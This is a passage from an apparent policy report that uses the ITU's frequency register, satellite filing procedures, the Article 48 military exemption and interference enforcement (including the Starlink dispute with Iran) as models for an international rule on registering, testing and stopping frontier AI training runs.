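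States can be formally bound by different versions of the radio regulations too, because they consent to revisions at different times. The United States has sometimes taken years to ratify them. Governments mostly apply the new frequency rules anyway, because their operators need equipment and satellites that work alongside everyone else's, so different legal versions can coexist for a while without a political split.

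Self-interest explains most of this. A country that ignores the common frequency plan may disrupt its neighbour's broadcasts, but its own stations suffer interference when the neighbour does the same. A company cannot solve the problem by signing a contract with one foreign partner, since interference may come from a station it has never dealt with. The conferences also work from several years of technical studies, and a country that needs an exception can often get a footnote in the frequency table instead of rejecting the whole treaty.

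An AI rule would have a few of these advantages. Very large training runs take place in a small number of data centres, and counting computing operations is easier than agreeing on what makes content harmful. A dangerous model could also harm the country that trained it, so governments share an interest in avoiding the worst accidents.

But the immediate incentives look much more like those behind the ITRs. If the United States respects Brazil's radio frequencies, it has a practical reason to expect the same from Brazil. If it stops an American company from training a model, Brazil has no comparable model to stop in return. The company takes a large, certain loss, while other countries share a benefit that nobody can measure well. States would also dispute the ITU's mandate, as they did over the Internet in 2012.

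Drafters could make the first two parts of the sample rule somewhat more like the radio rules by giving developers something in return. For instance, states might agree to accept one another's test results, so that a company that registered and tested a model at home would not have to repeat the tests in every market. Governments would then have a commercial reason to join, because their companies would lose that benefit if their country stayed out. The duty to stop offers no such reward to the developer that has to obey it, so the sponsors should expect the negotiation over that part to be like the one over the ITRs.

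## Registering AI systems: the frequency register as a model

Governments follow the Radio Regulations partly because they get a benefit in return, which they claim by filing with the Master International Frequency Register. The first part of the sample rule would also need an international register, so the frequency register is the obvious model. An AI register could copy much of the frequency register's paperwork, but the reasons for filing would be very different.

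### What an entry is worth

The ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau keeps the register, a central database of frequency assignments. A council of South Asian telecommunications regulators describes it as the definitive repository of these assignments (SATRC, 2025). An assignment is a government's authorisation for a particular radio station to use a particular frequency under set conditions. The register holds millions of them, mostly for stations on the ground.

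Under Article 8 of ITU's *Radioreglement 1979* (2023), the Dutch government's edition of the Radio Regulations now in force, an assignment that passes the Bureau's examination has the "right to international recognition". Other governments must take the assignment into account when they authorise their own stations, to avoid causing it harmful interference. If a station that breaks the allocation rules causes such interference, its operator must end it as soon as they learn of it.

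Priority also depends on the date of filing. The Bureau examines notices in the order in which they arrive, and a newcomer has to coordinate with those who filed earlier. An operator gains no priority by transmitting first without filing. A large communications satellite can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and its radio equipment is hard to change after launch, so the operator and its lenders want this protection before they spend the money.

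Governments must also notify the ITU of any frequency assignment that could cause harmful interference abroad or that serves international communication, although they can largely leave out military stations. Most satellite operators would file even without this duty.

### One satellite filing from start to finish

On 9 June 2019 the Bureau received a Saudi filing called ARABSAT-9A-30.5E. It covered a satellite of the Arab operator Arabsat in geostationary orbit at 30.5 degrees east. A satellite in this orbit circles the equator at the same rate as the Earth turns, so it stays above one spot. Arabsat could not file for itself because only a national administration, usually a ministry or a regulator, can do that.

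Satellite systems that need no coordination with other countries are now the only ones that begin with advance publication under Article 9 of the Radio Regulations. The government sends the Bureau a general description of the system no more than seven years, and preferably at least two, before the planned start. The Bureau publishes it within two months, and other governments then have four months to comment. Geostationary satellites normally need coordination, so a filing like Arabsat's would today begin with a coordination request.

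The request contains the technical details listed in Appendix 4 of the Regulations, such as the frequencies and the satellite's position. The Bureau has four months to check them, identify the governments whose satellites or stations the new satellite might affect, and publish the result. Those governments then have another four months to agree or object. A government that objects must supply data on its own assignments and suggest a solution if it can. A government that ignores the request and then the Bureau's reminders gives up its right to complain if the new satellite interferes with its own.

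The government then notifies the Bureau of the assignment under Article 11, no more than three years before the satellite goes into use. The Bureau checks whether the assignment fits the Table of Frequency Allocations, which divides the spectrum among types of service, and whether the government has completed coordination. If talks with another country failed, the Bureau can make its own estimate of the probable interference. If the assignment passes, the Bureau enters it in the Master Register, provisionally at first.

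The Bureau returns an assignment that is likely to cause interference, but the government can resubmit it and insist. The Bureau then enters it with a note of the countries whose assignments were the reason for the return, and the new satellite must immediately end any interference it causes to those assignments. A state can therefore register an assignment over another state's objection, but with weaker rights.

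The satellite must be in use within seven years of the Bureau receiving the request. For a geostationary satellite, this means that a satellite able to use the frequency has stayed at the notified position for 90 days in a row. The government must confirm this within 30 days of the end of that period. If the deadline passes with no satellite in use, the Bureau cancels the filing after warning the government. Arabsat's seven years ran out on 9 June 2026. An ITU circular on filings due to expire in the first half of that year listed Arabsat's among those for which the ITU did not seem to have received a notification.

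A recorded assignment can lapse as well. If the satellite stops working, the government has up to three years to bring the assignment back into use if it reports the suspension within six months. A later report shortens that period, and a government that waits more than 21 months to report loses the entry.

Filing is cheap by industry standards. ITU's *Report to the thirty-third meeting of the Radiocommunication Advisory Group* (2026) uses 20,000 Swiss francs per coordination request in its estimates. Since January 2026 the ITU has charged extra for large or costly constellations and has stopped governments from using their annual free entitlement on them. It also raised all filing fees by about 10 per cent for 2026 and 2027. ITU (2025) put the expected revenue from satellite filings at 14.5 million francs a year. ITU's *Rules of Procedure* (2025) include a rule for cancelling unpaid filings.

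Delay is a bigger problem for operators than the fees. In February 2026 the Bureau was taking 14 months to process a coordination request instead of the required four, partly because of vacant posts. With four more months for replies, a government could use up 18 months, more than a fifth of its seven years, before it knew which countries objected. The ITU Council has since put some of the organisation's 2025 savings towards clearing the backlog.

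### Satellites that exist only on paper

Governments with nothing to launch also file for entries, because an entry is valuable and costs little to request. In the late 1980s Tonga, a Pacific kingdom of about 100,000 people, filed for 16 geostationary positions. It had no satellites, but the positions were well placed for traffic between Asia and America. Intelsat, then an intergovernmental satellite operator, objected, and Tonga dropped all but a handful of the claims. A Tongan company leased positions to foreign operators.

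More recent filings are far larger, because constellations in low orbit need many satellites to cover the Earth. The journalist Cameron Hill lists several in *Weekly Wrap*. Rwanda filed for 337,320 satellites under the name Cinnamon-937 and has launched none of them. SpaceX applied through Tonga for 29,998 in 2023. At the end of 2025, China filed for about 203,000 on behalf of an institute that had no website. It submitted the applications for the two largest constellations, CTC-1 and CTC-2, a day before the institute was registered.

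SpaceX, the world's busiest launch company, put about 2,300 satellites into orbit in 2025. At that rate, launching the 203,000 satellites in China's filings would take 88 years. The applicants may be acting in good faith, since an operator may file for several designs before it knows which one it can finance. But a filing for satellites that never launch can delay other users, who have to coordinate with it for as long as it remains valid.

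The ITU has tried to fix this with due-diligence rules, dating from 1997, that require a government to name the satellite's manufacturer and launch provider and give details of the contracts. If the information is missing when the seven years end, the filing lapses. This catches applicants who never ordered a satellite, but only after they have held their place in the queue for years.

Another trick was to move an existing satellite from one position to the next, keeping it at each just long enough for the position to count as in use. Governments must now disclose whether they recently used the same satellite to secure a different position.

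The Bureau can also question an entry already in the register if reliable information suggests that nothing is using it. It asks the government for an explanation and sends two reminders. If the government does not answer, the Radio Regulations Board decides whether to cancel the entry. A 2024 agenda of the Board listed four such cases, involving the networks BRITE, KOSPAS, MESBAH and SJ-9.

### The 2019 deployment milestones

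A single satellite in orbit could once secure frequencies for a constellation of thousands, so the 2019 World Radiocommunication Conference added deployment milestones for constellations in certain frequency bands and services. An operator must deploy 10 per cent of its satellites within two years of the end of the seven-year period, 50 per cent within five years and all of them within seven. An operator that falls short keeps rights only in proportion to the number it has launched, as SpaceNews reported at the time.

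The table calculates the milestone dates for a British filing called L5, which is on the ITU's list of constellations subject to the rule, and for China's CTC-1. For older filings such as L5, the milestones count from 1 January 2021. The dates for CTC-1 assume that the Bureau received the request on 29 December 2025, that China uses the full seven years, and that the rule covers the bands China wants.

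| Stage | L5: 2,692 satellites | CTC-1: 96,714 satellites |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone period begins | 1 January 2021 | December 2032 |
| 10 per cent | About 269 by January 2023 | About 9,671 by December 2034 |
| 50 per cent | 1,346 by January 2026 | 48,357 by December 2037 |
| 100 per cent | 2,692 by January 2028 | 96,714 by December 2039 |

L5 met the first milestone with 279 satellites, about 10 per cent of the original number. The list dates from April 2025, before the second deadline. If the count had still been 279 in January 2026, a proportional cut would have left L5 with rights for 558 satellites, a fifth of the original number. Several other constellations on the list are also very close to 10 per cent, such as Norway's STEAM-1 with 442 of 4,408. The figures therefore probably show what governments reported at the milestone, and the number in orbit may be higher.

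COMMSTELLATION, a Canadian filing for 118 satellites, missed the first milestone with only one deployed. A proportional cut would leave it with about ten. The ITU can make exceptions, however. It extended a deadline for Open Cosmos but halved its constellation, according to a headline in Space Intel Report.

According to ITU's *Non geostationary satellite systems*, the milestones are meant to keep the register reasonably close to what operators have deployed. They work slowly. Ten filings on the April 2025 list had 11,970 notified satellites between them but only one deployed each, and most of the ten had not yet reached their first milestone. Cameron Hill warns that an applicant could tie up spectrum for 14 years, because it can wait seven years to launch one satellite and then has seven more to complete the constellation. CTC-1 would not have to show serious progress until the end of 2034.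 By then it would need more satellites than the roughly 9,357 that SpaceX had in low orbit when Hill wrote.

Cameron Hill also asks whether the ITU should charge market-based fees for filings. A price per satellite would discourage exaggerated claims much sooner than a deadline in the 2030s. But it would favour rich operators over poor countries that want to keep a position for later, and those countries have votes at the ITU.

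### What a notice about an AI model would contain

Part one of the sample rule could use much of this procedure. The table compares the two for a hypothetical company planning a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations.

| Question | Frequency register | AI register |
|---|---|---|
| Who files? | The national administration, for the operator | The government with jurisdiction over the developer |
| What does it disclose? | Frequencies, position, area served and other technical details | Developer, data centres, number of chips, planned operations and dates |
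| Who can respond? | Governments whose stations the new one might affect | No obvious group, so every party receives the notice |
| Who checks it? | The Bureau, against the allocation table and earlier filings | A secretariat, for completeness and consistency |
| What counts as use? | A working satellite at its position for 90 days | The start of training, with a report of the total at the end |
| What lapses? | The place in the queue, and later the recorded rights | The notice, so the developer needs a new one before it trains |

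The secretariat could use simple arithmetic to check whether the figures in a notice are consistent. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, at the rate assumed for the sample rule, performs about 3.5 × 10^24 operations a day and would need about 87 days for this run. If a notice gave the same chips and dates but a total of 9 × 10^25, just below the threshold, an official could see that the total did not match the chips and dates. The check would not reveal whether the developer had told its government the truth about the chips.

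The time limits would have to be much shorter, because four months for publication and four for replies would be longer than the training run. A notice 30 days before training would give other governments time to ask questions. Nobody would need to approve it, because part one only requires states to notify. The notice could expire if training did not begin within six months, and a developer that wanted to go well beyond the planned total would have to file again.

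The practice of publishing entries is harder to copy for AI systems. The Bureau publishes the details of satellite filings because other operators need them to avoid interference. Nobody needs the details of a training run for that purpose, and competitors would learn from a public notice when to expect a new model. A sensible compromise would be to publish a short entry and show the rest only to governments that had joined the treaty. Some companies would still object, since one of those governments might pass the information to a rival company in its own country.

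Satellite operators can also choose the country through which they file, as SpaceX did with Tonga. An AI company could likewise train its systems through a subsidiary in a state with a small, friendly regulator. To prevent this, the treaty could require notices from both the state where the parent company has its headquarters and the state where the data centre stands. The secretariat could then compare the notices and see when only one state had filed.

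### A register with no reward and no signal

The frequency register works because two stations can interfere with each other. If a company in California and a company in Shanghai each train a model above 10^26 operations in the same month, neither training run interferes with the other, so registering first would not protect either developer. Registration would bring paperwork, attention from other governments and, under the other two parts of the rule, tests and perhaps an order to stop.

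Governments file for too many satellites, and the ITU has spent decades removing claims from the frequency register. An AI register would have the opposite problem, with training runs going unregistered. Deadlines and milestones would not fix this, because they can only cancel existing entries.

An unregistered radio transmitter is also hard to hide from anyone it affects. A neighbouring country can detect the interference, locate its source with direction-finding equipment and complain to the government responsible. A training run has no such effect that a neighbour could measure, because its signals stay inside the data centre or on private links.

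Outsiders can see a large data centre in satellite photographs, estimate its electricity supply, and perhaps count the chips its owner has bought. But the owner could be using the same building to answer customers' questions with an existing model or to train a dozen smaller ones. A site with 100,000 chips can pass the sample threshold in a month, so its size shows that a registrable run is possible, not that one has taken place.

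Governments, unlike developers, might still benefit from the register. The United States and China would probably each like advance notice of the other's very large training runs. If each received the other's notices only while it filed its own, both would have a reason to keep filing. That exchange could support a modest register, but it would be fragile because each government would suspect the other of leaving out its most important runs, and neither could easily check.

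### Registration duties already in force

Several governments already require AI companies to file information, and their experience suggests what could replace the missing reward for registering. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. Because companies plan their computing power in advance, the notice can fall due before training ends. The Commission publishes a list of these models and can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

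China requires providers of services that can influence public opinion to file details of their algorithms with the authorities. In 2023 it applied this requirement, together with a security assessment, to generative AI, and the authorities publish lists of registered services. The rules mainly address the content that services provide to the Chinese public, so a company that trained a very capable model and used it only for its own research would be largely outside the system.

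California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, issue a report when they release a new frontier model and tell a state office about critical safety incidents, but it has no register of training runs. President Biden's revoked order remains the closest precedent for part one of the sample rule.

The European and Chinese duties have survived, and both apply to companies that want to offer something to the public in those markets. A developer files in Brussels to reach European customers, much as a satellite operator files in Geneva to get a clear frequency. Unlike the EU and China, the ITU doesn't control access to a large market, so its members would themselves have to reward developers for filing.

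### What could replace the reward

The most direct substitute is market access. States in the treaty could agree to ban the sale of any model above the threshold unless its developer's government had registered it before training. This would matter a great deal to a company that earned half its revenue abroad. The date of receipt would be important, as it is for satellites, because a developer could otherwise train in secret and register on the day of release. States could penalize late notice by delaying the model's entry to their markets, for example by six months, which would give competitors a long time to gain ground.

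Barring unregistered models from the market would leave two large gaps. A developer that keeps a model for its own use has no sales to block, and such a model could be among the most dangerous. A ban on sales would also do little to stop people from using a model whose weights, the numbers that make it work, have been published for anyone to download. Countries would also find it hard to keep a promise to exclude unregistered models if the best model in the world were one of them, because their own businesses would want it.

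Chips would be a stronger lever in one respect, because a developer needs them before training. As in Belfield's proposal, exporting countries could use them as an inducement, in this case by licensing large shipments only to data centres in states that file notices. The secretariat could also compare the number of chips in each licence with the notices.

But few governments control the chip supply, and the most important is the United States. American developers do not need an export licence to buy chips at home, so the reward would be weakest in the country with the most frontier companies. China is building its own chip industry to escape such pressure. Restricting chips would mostly influence third countries that want large data centres, such as the Gulf states. That would be useful if developers began moving training there to avoid the rule, but it would not bring in the two governments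 that matter most at present.

Mutual recognition of tests would spare registered developers from repeating them in every market. This reward is the closest to how the radio system works, because members would give it to one another. Its value would grow as more states joined, just as a recorded frequency is worth more when more countries respect it. Recognizing tests is also easier for governments than refusing a popular product.

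The benefit is small today, because few countries require tests for dangerous abilities before release. It would also depend on members trusting each other's testers. If one member passed every model its own companies submitted, the others would stop accepting its results, and its developers would no longer have this reason to register. As with market access, a developer that never released its model would gain nothing.

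Combining these rewards seems more promising than relying on any one of them. Mutual recognition could attract developers that want to sell abroad, and those that register late could be penalised with delayed access. Chip licences could cover new data centres in third countries. None of these measures would reach an unreleased model that an American or Chinese company trained at home on chips it already owned. Registration of such models would depend on the developer's own government, and on whether that government valued the notices it received in return.

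Fees would not be a serious obstacle. If governments filed 20 notices a year at the price of a satellite coordination request, the register would collect 400,000 francs, enough for perhaps two or three staff. Five times that price would still be tiny compared with a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Charging developers after a run would make more sense than charging them before it, so that the fee does not give them another reason not to report the run.

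If registration brought benefits, an AI register would have some of the same problems as the frequency register. If chip licences depended on registered plans, a developer could register plans for enormous training runs to secure chips before its competitors did, and a government might encourage it. Exporting states would then need a milestone rule of their own, such as releasing the second half of a shipment only after the developer had installed the first half and reported what it was training.

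## The exemption for military installations

Under Article 48 of the ITU Constitution, a government that files for a frequency can tell the ITU that the station is military, and ITU officials then lose much of their power to question the entry. Governments with frontier AI developers want frontier models for their armed forces, so they would probably demand a similar exemption under the sample rule.

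### What Article 48 provides

The article has three provisions:

1. Member States "retain their entire freedom with regard to military radio installations".
2. These installations must still, so far as possible, observe the rules on helping in distress and preventing harmful interference, and the rules on which frequencies and types of emission to use.
3. When they carry messages for the public, or take part in another service under the Administrative Regulations, they must in general follow the ordinary rules for that service.

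A navy can run its own radio network as it likes, but it should answer a ship's distress call if it can. If it also carries telephone calls for the residents of a remote island, it should generally run that service as a telephone company would. The duty to prevent interference matters most in jamming cases, such as the interference with satellite navigation in Finland and the Baltic states that ITU's *Harmful Interference to Radio Navigation Satellite Service* describes.

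The exemption dates from the first general radio treaty, signed in Berlin in 1906. Navies were among the main users of radio at the time, and the treaty mostly covered commercial messages between ships and the shore. It left governments free to run naval and military stations as they wished, except that these stations had to respond to distress calls and avoid disturbing other stations. Military stations that handled public messages at sea also had to follow the ordinary rules for those messages. The 1932 Madrid convention put the clause into roughly its present form, including the words "so far as possible".

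### Who decides that a station is military

In practice, each state decides whether its stations are exempt. The 2015 World Radiocommunication Conference concluded that a government must invoke Article 48 expressly. Once a government had done so, neither the Radiocommunication Bureau nor the Radio Regulations Board, the 12 elected members who hear disputes about the register, could ask for information about the station. The conference also noted that the article covers military installations and not government stations in general, but nobody had the power to check whether a station was military.

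The exemption in Article 48 gave governments a way to block the Bureau's usual inquiries into unused entries. ITU's *Summary of Decisions of the 90th Meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2022) describes complaints that some governments had invoked it only after such an inquiry began, or for frequencies with no military use.

The best-documented case concerns four Indian satellite networks called INSAT, at 48 degrees east. In 2013 the Bureau asked India about them because no satellite seemed to be there. India invoked Article 48 and the Bureau dropped the inquiry. The Bureau did not publish such invocations, so Germany learned of this one only in 2017, according to ITU's *Minutes of the 77th Meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2018). Germany argued that the entries had lapsed long before India invoked the article, and that an official Indian website did not indicate any military use.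 Norway and France supported Germany. Public information suggested that no satellite had used the filings between 2011 and 2017, and India had not reported a suspension.

The Board's members disagreed about what they could do. Ms Wilson, the vice-chair, thought the Board had nothing left to decide once India had invoked the exemption. Mr Strelets wanted proper proof of misuse, such as contracts leasing the satellites' capacity to commercial customers. Mr Ito pointed out that governments regularly relied on their "entire freedom" but never on the provision about public services. That provision might apply here, he said, because broadcasting frequencies implied public use. The Board asked India to respond.

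India replied that all the frequencies were for military use. According to ITU's *Minutes of the 78th Meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2018), the Board concluded in July 2018 that it had no mandate to make decisions on Article 48. It only reminded governments of the provision on public services. Under the practice at the time, nobody could have established whether India had misused the article.

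### The 2022 resolution on abuse

The Board then asked the 2022 Plenipotentiary Conference in Bucharest to limit the exemption to frequencies that only the military uses, and to let officials seek clarification when reliable information suggested that a frequency had other uses. *Invocation of Article 48 of the ITU Constitution* (2022), a proposal from the European Conference of Postal and Telecommunications Administrations (CEPT), went further. It would have required states to use separate frequencies for military and civilian stations whenever they invoked the article.

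The conference adopted a milder text on 11 October 2022, according to Agerpres' *ITU 2022 resolution on military radio frequencies for national defence services* (2022). ITU's *Resolution 216 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2023) requires a government to invoke the article explicitly, use the frequency for military installations and revoke the invocation if that use ends. If the government uses the frequency for anything else, the ordinary rules apply. The Bureau may ask for clarification if it gives its reasons, and the Board may decide that the exemption does not apply. The resolution only invites states to consider separate frequencies.

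This improves on the INSAT case, but a determined government can still resist. It can withhold any information whose disclosure might harm its defence installations. It can also appeal to the next World Radiocommunication Conference, which suspends the Board's decision until the conference rules. That could take years.

A dispute between Lithuania and Russia shows that ITU officials can rule on interference without secret military information. In 2019 Lithuania sought agreement for 11 frequency assignments for mobile communications. Russia objected, invoking Article 48 for satellite ground stations that it did not identify. Lithuania registered its assignments anyway, but on condition that they neither interfere with the Russian stations nor claim protection from them. The Board removed these conditions in March 2023, according to ITU minutes. It did not need to know where the military stations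 were, because the Bureau had calculated that the Lithuanian signals stayed below the permitted strength at the Russian border. At the next meeting, Belarus asked for clarification of how the article applies, as an ITU agenda shows.

### Whether the exemption would cover AI

Read literally, Article 48 exempts military radio installations, not AI. The annex to the ITU Constitution defines radiocommunication as telecommunication by radio waves, so a data centre that trains a model is not a radio installation, even if an army owns it. The Constitution also places the article in a chapter called "Special Provisions for Radio" (ITU, 1992). If a model controlled a military radar, the article would cover the radar but not the earlier training of the model.

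An AI rule in the International Telecommunication Regulations would apply to the armed forces unless its drafters added an exemption. So would a separate AI treaty, because Article 48 would not apply to it. Governments that wanted an exemption would have to ask for it and defend its wording.

States would probably win an exemption for military AI. They have kept their armed forces outside many technical treaties, including the 1944 Chicago Convention on aviation, which applies only to civil aircraft, and the main treaty on safety at sea, which generally exempts warships. A defence ministry could also argue that Article 48 mentions only radio because the ITU never had any power over military computing. The International Court of Justice's warning that disarmament belongs to the UN itself would support that argument.

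The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention is a counterexample, since it covers military sites and lets international inspectors visit them. But its parties had agreed to give up chemical weapons altogether, whereas the United States and China have not agreed to give up military AI. Either country could enter a reservation or stay out of a new treaty if other states refused the exemption. The literal reading is more accurate as a description of present law, but the political reading is more useful for predicting what a new treaty would contain.

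### How AI laws exclude defence

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems that anyone, whether an army or a private company, sells or uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to the Act's recitals, a system intended for both civilian and military purposes must comply, though this does not restrict the armed forces' own use of it. If someone later uses a military system for civilian work, the Act applies to that use.

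The EU AI Act's military exclusion mentions AI systems but not the general-purpose models inside them, whereas its exclusion for scientific research mentions both. A company that sells a frontier model in the EU is therefore not exempt from the duties on general-purpose models just because its customer is a military. Those duties would normally not apply to a model that an army trains and keeps for itself, because nobody has put it on the market.

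The Council of Europe's AI treaty has a broader exclusion. It does not cover national defence, which is also outside the Council's mandate. A state need not apply the treaty to national security, including the work of intelligence agencies, on the understanding that the state respects international law and its own democratic institutions. The treaty also excludes most research on systems not yet available for use, so it would seldom apply to a training run, even in a civilian laboratory.

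President Biden's order, since revoked, instead used the Defense Production Act, a law on supplies for national defence, to make companies report large training runs, even when the customer was the military. A separate memorandum covered the government's own national security systems. None of these measures requires a government to tell another country about a model that its armed forces train for themselves.

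The sample rule has a timing problem that the AI Act mostly avoids. Regulators applying the Act can look at how someone sells or uses a system, but the sample rule requires notice before training, when a developer may not know who its customers will be. An exemption based on use would have to rely on what the government says it intends.

### Three dual-use models

The results below assume that states have given the ITU or a separate treaty the power to regulate training. The middle column shows how the three provisions of Article 48 would apply to AI by analogy.

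| Model | No military exemption | Exemption copied from Article 48 | EU AI Act approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial frontier model that a defence ministry also uses | Covered | Covered in general, because it serves the public | Covered, but the ministry's own use is not |
| Model trained in a military data centre | Covered | Exempt if it serves only the armed forces | Exempt if its use is exclusively military |
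| Civilian model later adapted for military use | Original and adapted versions covered | Original covered, adapted version exempt | Original covered, adapted version exempt if its use is exclusively military |

Military and civilian customers already commonly use the same AI models. In 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which also sell their models to the public. If a military customer were enough for an exemption, the rule would not cover most of the leading American developers. Drafters could avoid this by treating the shared model as civilian and exempting only a separate version that a defense ministry runs on its own networks. Resolution 216 suggests a similar separation for frequencies. The ministry would lose little secrecy, because the company already advertises the shared model.

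For the second model, ownership of the building is a poor test. The US Air Force offered land on several bases in 2025 for companies to build AI data centres, and a company could train an ordinary commercial model in one of them. The exemption should depend on who will use the model. Every approach except the literal one would still exempt a model that an army trains only for its own use. Outsiders would also struggle to check the army's claim that only it will use the model, because they would have no evidence comparable to the signal strength that the Bureau calculated in the Lithuanian case.

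The third model may need very little new training. Suppose a company registers and tests a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, and a defence ministry then uses another 10^24 to train it on classified data and remove its refusals to help with attacks. This adds about 0.3 per cent to the total. The ministry's version needs a new notice if the threshold counts all the training a model has had, unless an exemption applies, but no notice is due if the threshold counts only the new training.

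The sensible rule is to exempt the adapted version but keep the duties on the original. The adapted version would need a new notice and new tests if the ministry or a contractor later offered it to civilian customers. Resolution 216 is similar, since a government that revokes its invocation of Article 48 must supply the information the ordinary rules require.

A military exemption makes no difference to models too small for the rule to cover. In 2024 news organisations reported that Chinese researchers with military links had built a tool on a version of Meta's Llama, a model anyone could download. Training that version took hundreds of times less computing power than the sample threshold, so the rule would not have covered it even without an exemption.

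### How much of the sample rule would survive

A full exemption would leave very little of the rule, because a state could declare any model military and others would have no right to question it. Governments would still send notices about commercial runs they were happy to disclose. But a government could call a run military before it began and let the company sell the model afterwards, or wait until a model failed a test and then declare it military to avoid the duty to stop. The Bureau's director saw the same danger in the INSAT discussion and suggested that governments should not be able to invoke Article 48 retroactively.

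Without an exemption, the rule would formally cover military models too, but governments with frontier developers would have strong reasons to reject it. A military cyber unit may want to build a model because it can break into protected networks, the same ability that would be a reason to stop a civilian product. Sharing the test result would also show rivals what the unit can do.

A partial exemption could keep much more of the rule in force. It would need at least these conditions:

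- The government declares the exemption before training begins.
- Only the armed forces may use the model.
- The government still files a short notice that a military run above the threshold will take place, without its location or purpose.
- The exemption ends if anyone offers the model to civilian users.

The duty to notify would still apply in full to commercial models and in outline to military ones. The duties to test and to stop would still apply to commercial models, which include most of the frontier models that outsiders know about today. Intelligence agencies would probably want the same terms as the armed forces. If the treaty extended the exemption to these agencies, it should name them, because a general exemption for "national security" could cover almost any large AI project.

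States could also keep military models subject to the biological weapons test. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its parties to develop such weapons, so a government could hardly object in principle to stopping a model that helps a novice make one. A defence laboratory might still want the model for research on protection against disease. The government would also be testing its own models with no outside check.

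Even the short notice would be hard to obtain. Armed forces register many of their frequencies because, as Resolution 216 confirms, a station has no right to international protection unless it is in the register, but a notice about a military training run would bring no such protection. Under a partial exemption, the rules would also cover less of the frontier if governments moved their most advanced projects into defence ministries. A state that expected its best model to fail a test could put the project under its defence ministry from the start, and other governments would then learn only that a large run was about to begin.

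## Detecting and answering breaches

A government could also break the sample rule without claiming an exemption, for instance by letting a company release a model that had failed a listed test. Other states would then have to discover the breach, prove it and respond. The ITU already has such a procedure for radio, which is well suited to accidents but has done little to restrain governments that break the rules on purpose.

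### How an interference complaint proceeds

The Radio Regulations call interference harmful if it endangers a safety service, such as air navigation, or seriously degrades, obstructs or repeatedly interrupts another radio service. ITU's *Article 15 Interferences* sets out most of the procedure. Suppose listeners in Denmark lose a short-wave programme from Sweden because a station in a third country is transmitting on the same frequency. The complaint could go through six steps:

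1. A Danish monitoring station measures the unwanted signal and takes a bearing on it. Bearings from several places cross at the source. Denmark sends the results to Sweden, whose service is suffering.
2. Sweden asks other governments for more measurements if it needs them, then writes to the government responsible for the interfering station. That government must acknowledge the message as soon as possible, but doing so does not mean that it accepts responsibility.
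3. If the interference continues, Sweden can send a formal report of an infringement. A government that has information of an infringement by one of its stations must establish the facts and take the necessary action.
4. Sweden can ask the Radiocommunication Bureau to act, and must then supply the technical details and copies of its letters. The Bureau helps to find the source, contacts the other government and prepares a report.
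5. The Radio Regulations Board considers the report and makes recommendations to the governments concerned.
6. If the problem persists, the Board can raise it in a report to the next World Radiocommunication Conference, which can change the rules.

Operators can settle an interference case directly if their governments agree. When interference affects distress calls or flight safety, governments must act as soon as they hear of it.

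The later steps are slow. The Board plans to meet in February, May and September 2027, according to ITU's *Résumé des décisions de la 102ème réunion* (2026), the record of its July 2026 meeting. A training run of 3 × 10^26 operations would take about 87 days, so it could start and finish between two of those meetings.

### What the ITU can and cannot order

The Board can ask governments for explanations, find that one of them has broken the rules and urge it to stop. It cannot fine a government or switch off a transmitter. A paper for a 2020 ITU seminar said that the regulations contain "no real enforcement mechanism" apart from the dispute procedures in Article 56 of the Constitution and an optional protocol.

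The Board's firmest powers concern entries in the Master Register, which a government can lose for leaving its frequencies unused. In July 2026 the Board ordered the Bureau to delete the frequencies of a Chinese satellite network, BLMIT-1, because China had not answered an inquiry and two reminders about whether the network was still operating. At the same meeting it repeated that it could not suspend the frequencies of the Starlink satellites, although it had found that the responsible government had not complied with the rules.

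Article 56 lets states settle a dispute by negotiation, through diplomatic channels, under another treaty or by any method they agree on. If they use none of these, either side may turn to arbitration. Each side appoints an arbitrator, the two arbitrators choose a third, and their decision is final and binding. But a government can stall by not appointing anyone. Under the optional protocol, the Secretary-General can appoint an arbitrator for a party that has not done so within three months, but the protocol applies only between states that have joined it. No state is publicly known to have taken an ITU dispute to arbitration.

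That leaves three working sanctions. The first is loss of protection, which means that the operator of a station outside the rules cannot demand that others avoid interfering with it. This matters a great deal to a satellite company but hardly at all to a jammer, whose signal is meant only to disrupt.

Publicity is another possible response to a breach. Under a resolution that the Plenipotentiary Conference revised in 2022, a government can ask the ITU to publish its case on a web page. Norway and the United States both objected when Iran asked for this over Starlink, which suggests that they thought publication could do them some harm.

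National licensing is the strongest of the three. A regulator can fine an operator, seize its equipment or withdraw its licence, and a foreign government can refuse to let the operator do business there. Under an AI treaty, the equivalents would be the loss of mutual recognition of tests, a published finding, and penalties under national law. As in radio, national penalties would depend on a government's willingness to act against its own company.

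### Starlink in Iran

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite Internet service, has no licence in Iran. People there use terminals that Iran says were smuggled in, with accounts registered at foreign addresses. Iran's complaint first came before the Board in March 2023. It concerned unauthorised transmission, not interference, so it relied on the rule that a transmitter needs a licence from the country where it operates. It also relied on Resolution 22, which requires the government that filed for a satellite system to help stop unlicensed terminals. Norway had filed for these satellites, with the United States listed as an associated administration.

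According to ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services in the territory of the Islamic Republic*, Norway and the United States replied that SpaceX's contracts limited where customers could use the service, and that checking every terminal's location was not feasible. The Board noticed that terminals in Iran triggered a warning message in English and Persian, which implied that the system could locate them. The Board later pointed out that Starlink had located and disabled more than 2,500 illegal terminals in another area.

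In March 2026, after three years, the Board found that Norway had not complied with its obligations. Norway had already said it would not force the company to act unless the rules explicitly required it, and the United States said the Board was exceeding its mandate. Neither government replied to Iran's next complaint, which the Board considered in July. In October, Iran summoned the Norwegian ambassador, according to Tehran Times' *Iran protests Norway’s inaction over unauthorized Starlink operations*.

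The company changed its behaviour only slightly. It disabled the individual terminals that Iran had identified, but the service continued. Iran also acted against the service directly. In Tehran Times' *Iran develops countermeasures against Starlink*, an official claims that Iranian technology disrupted about 80 per cent of Starlink's data packets during unrest in December. Outsiders have not confirmed the figure.

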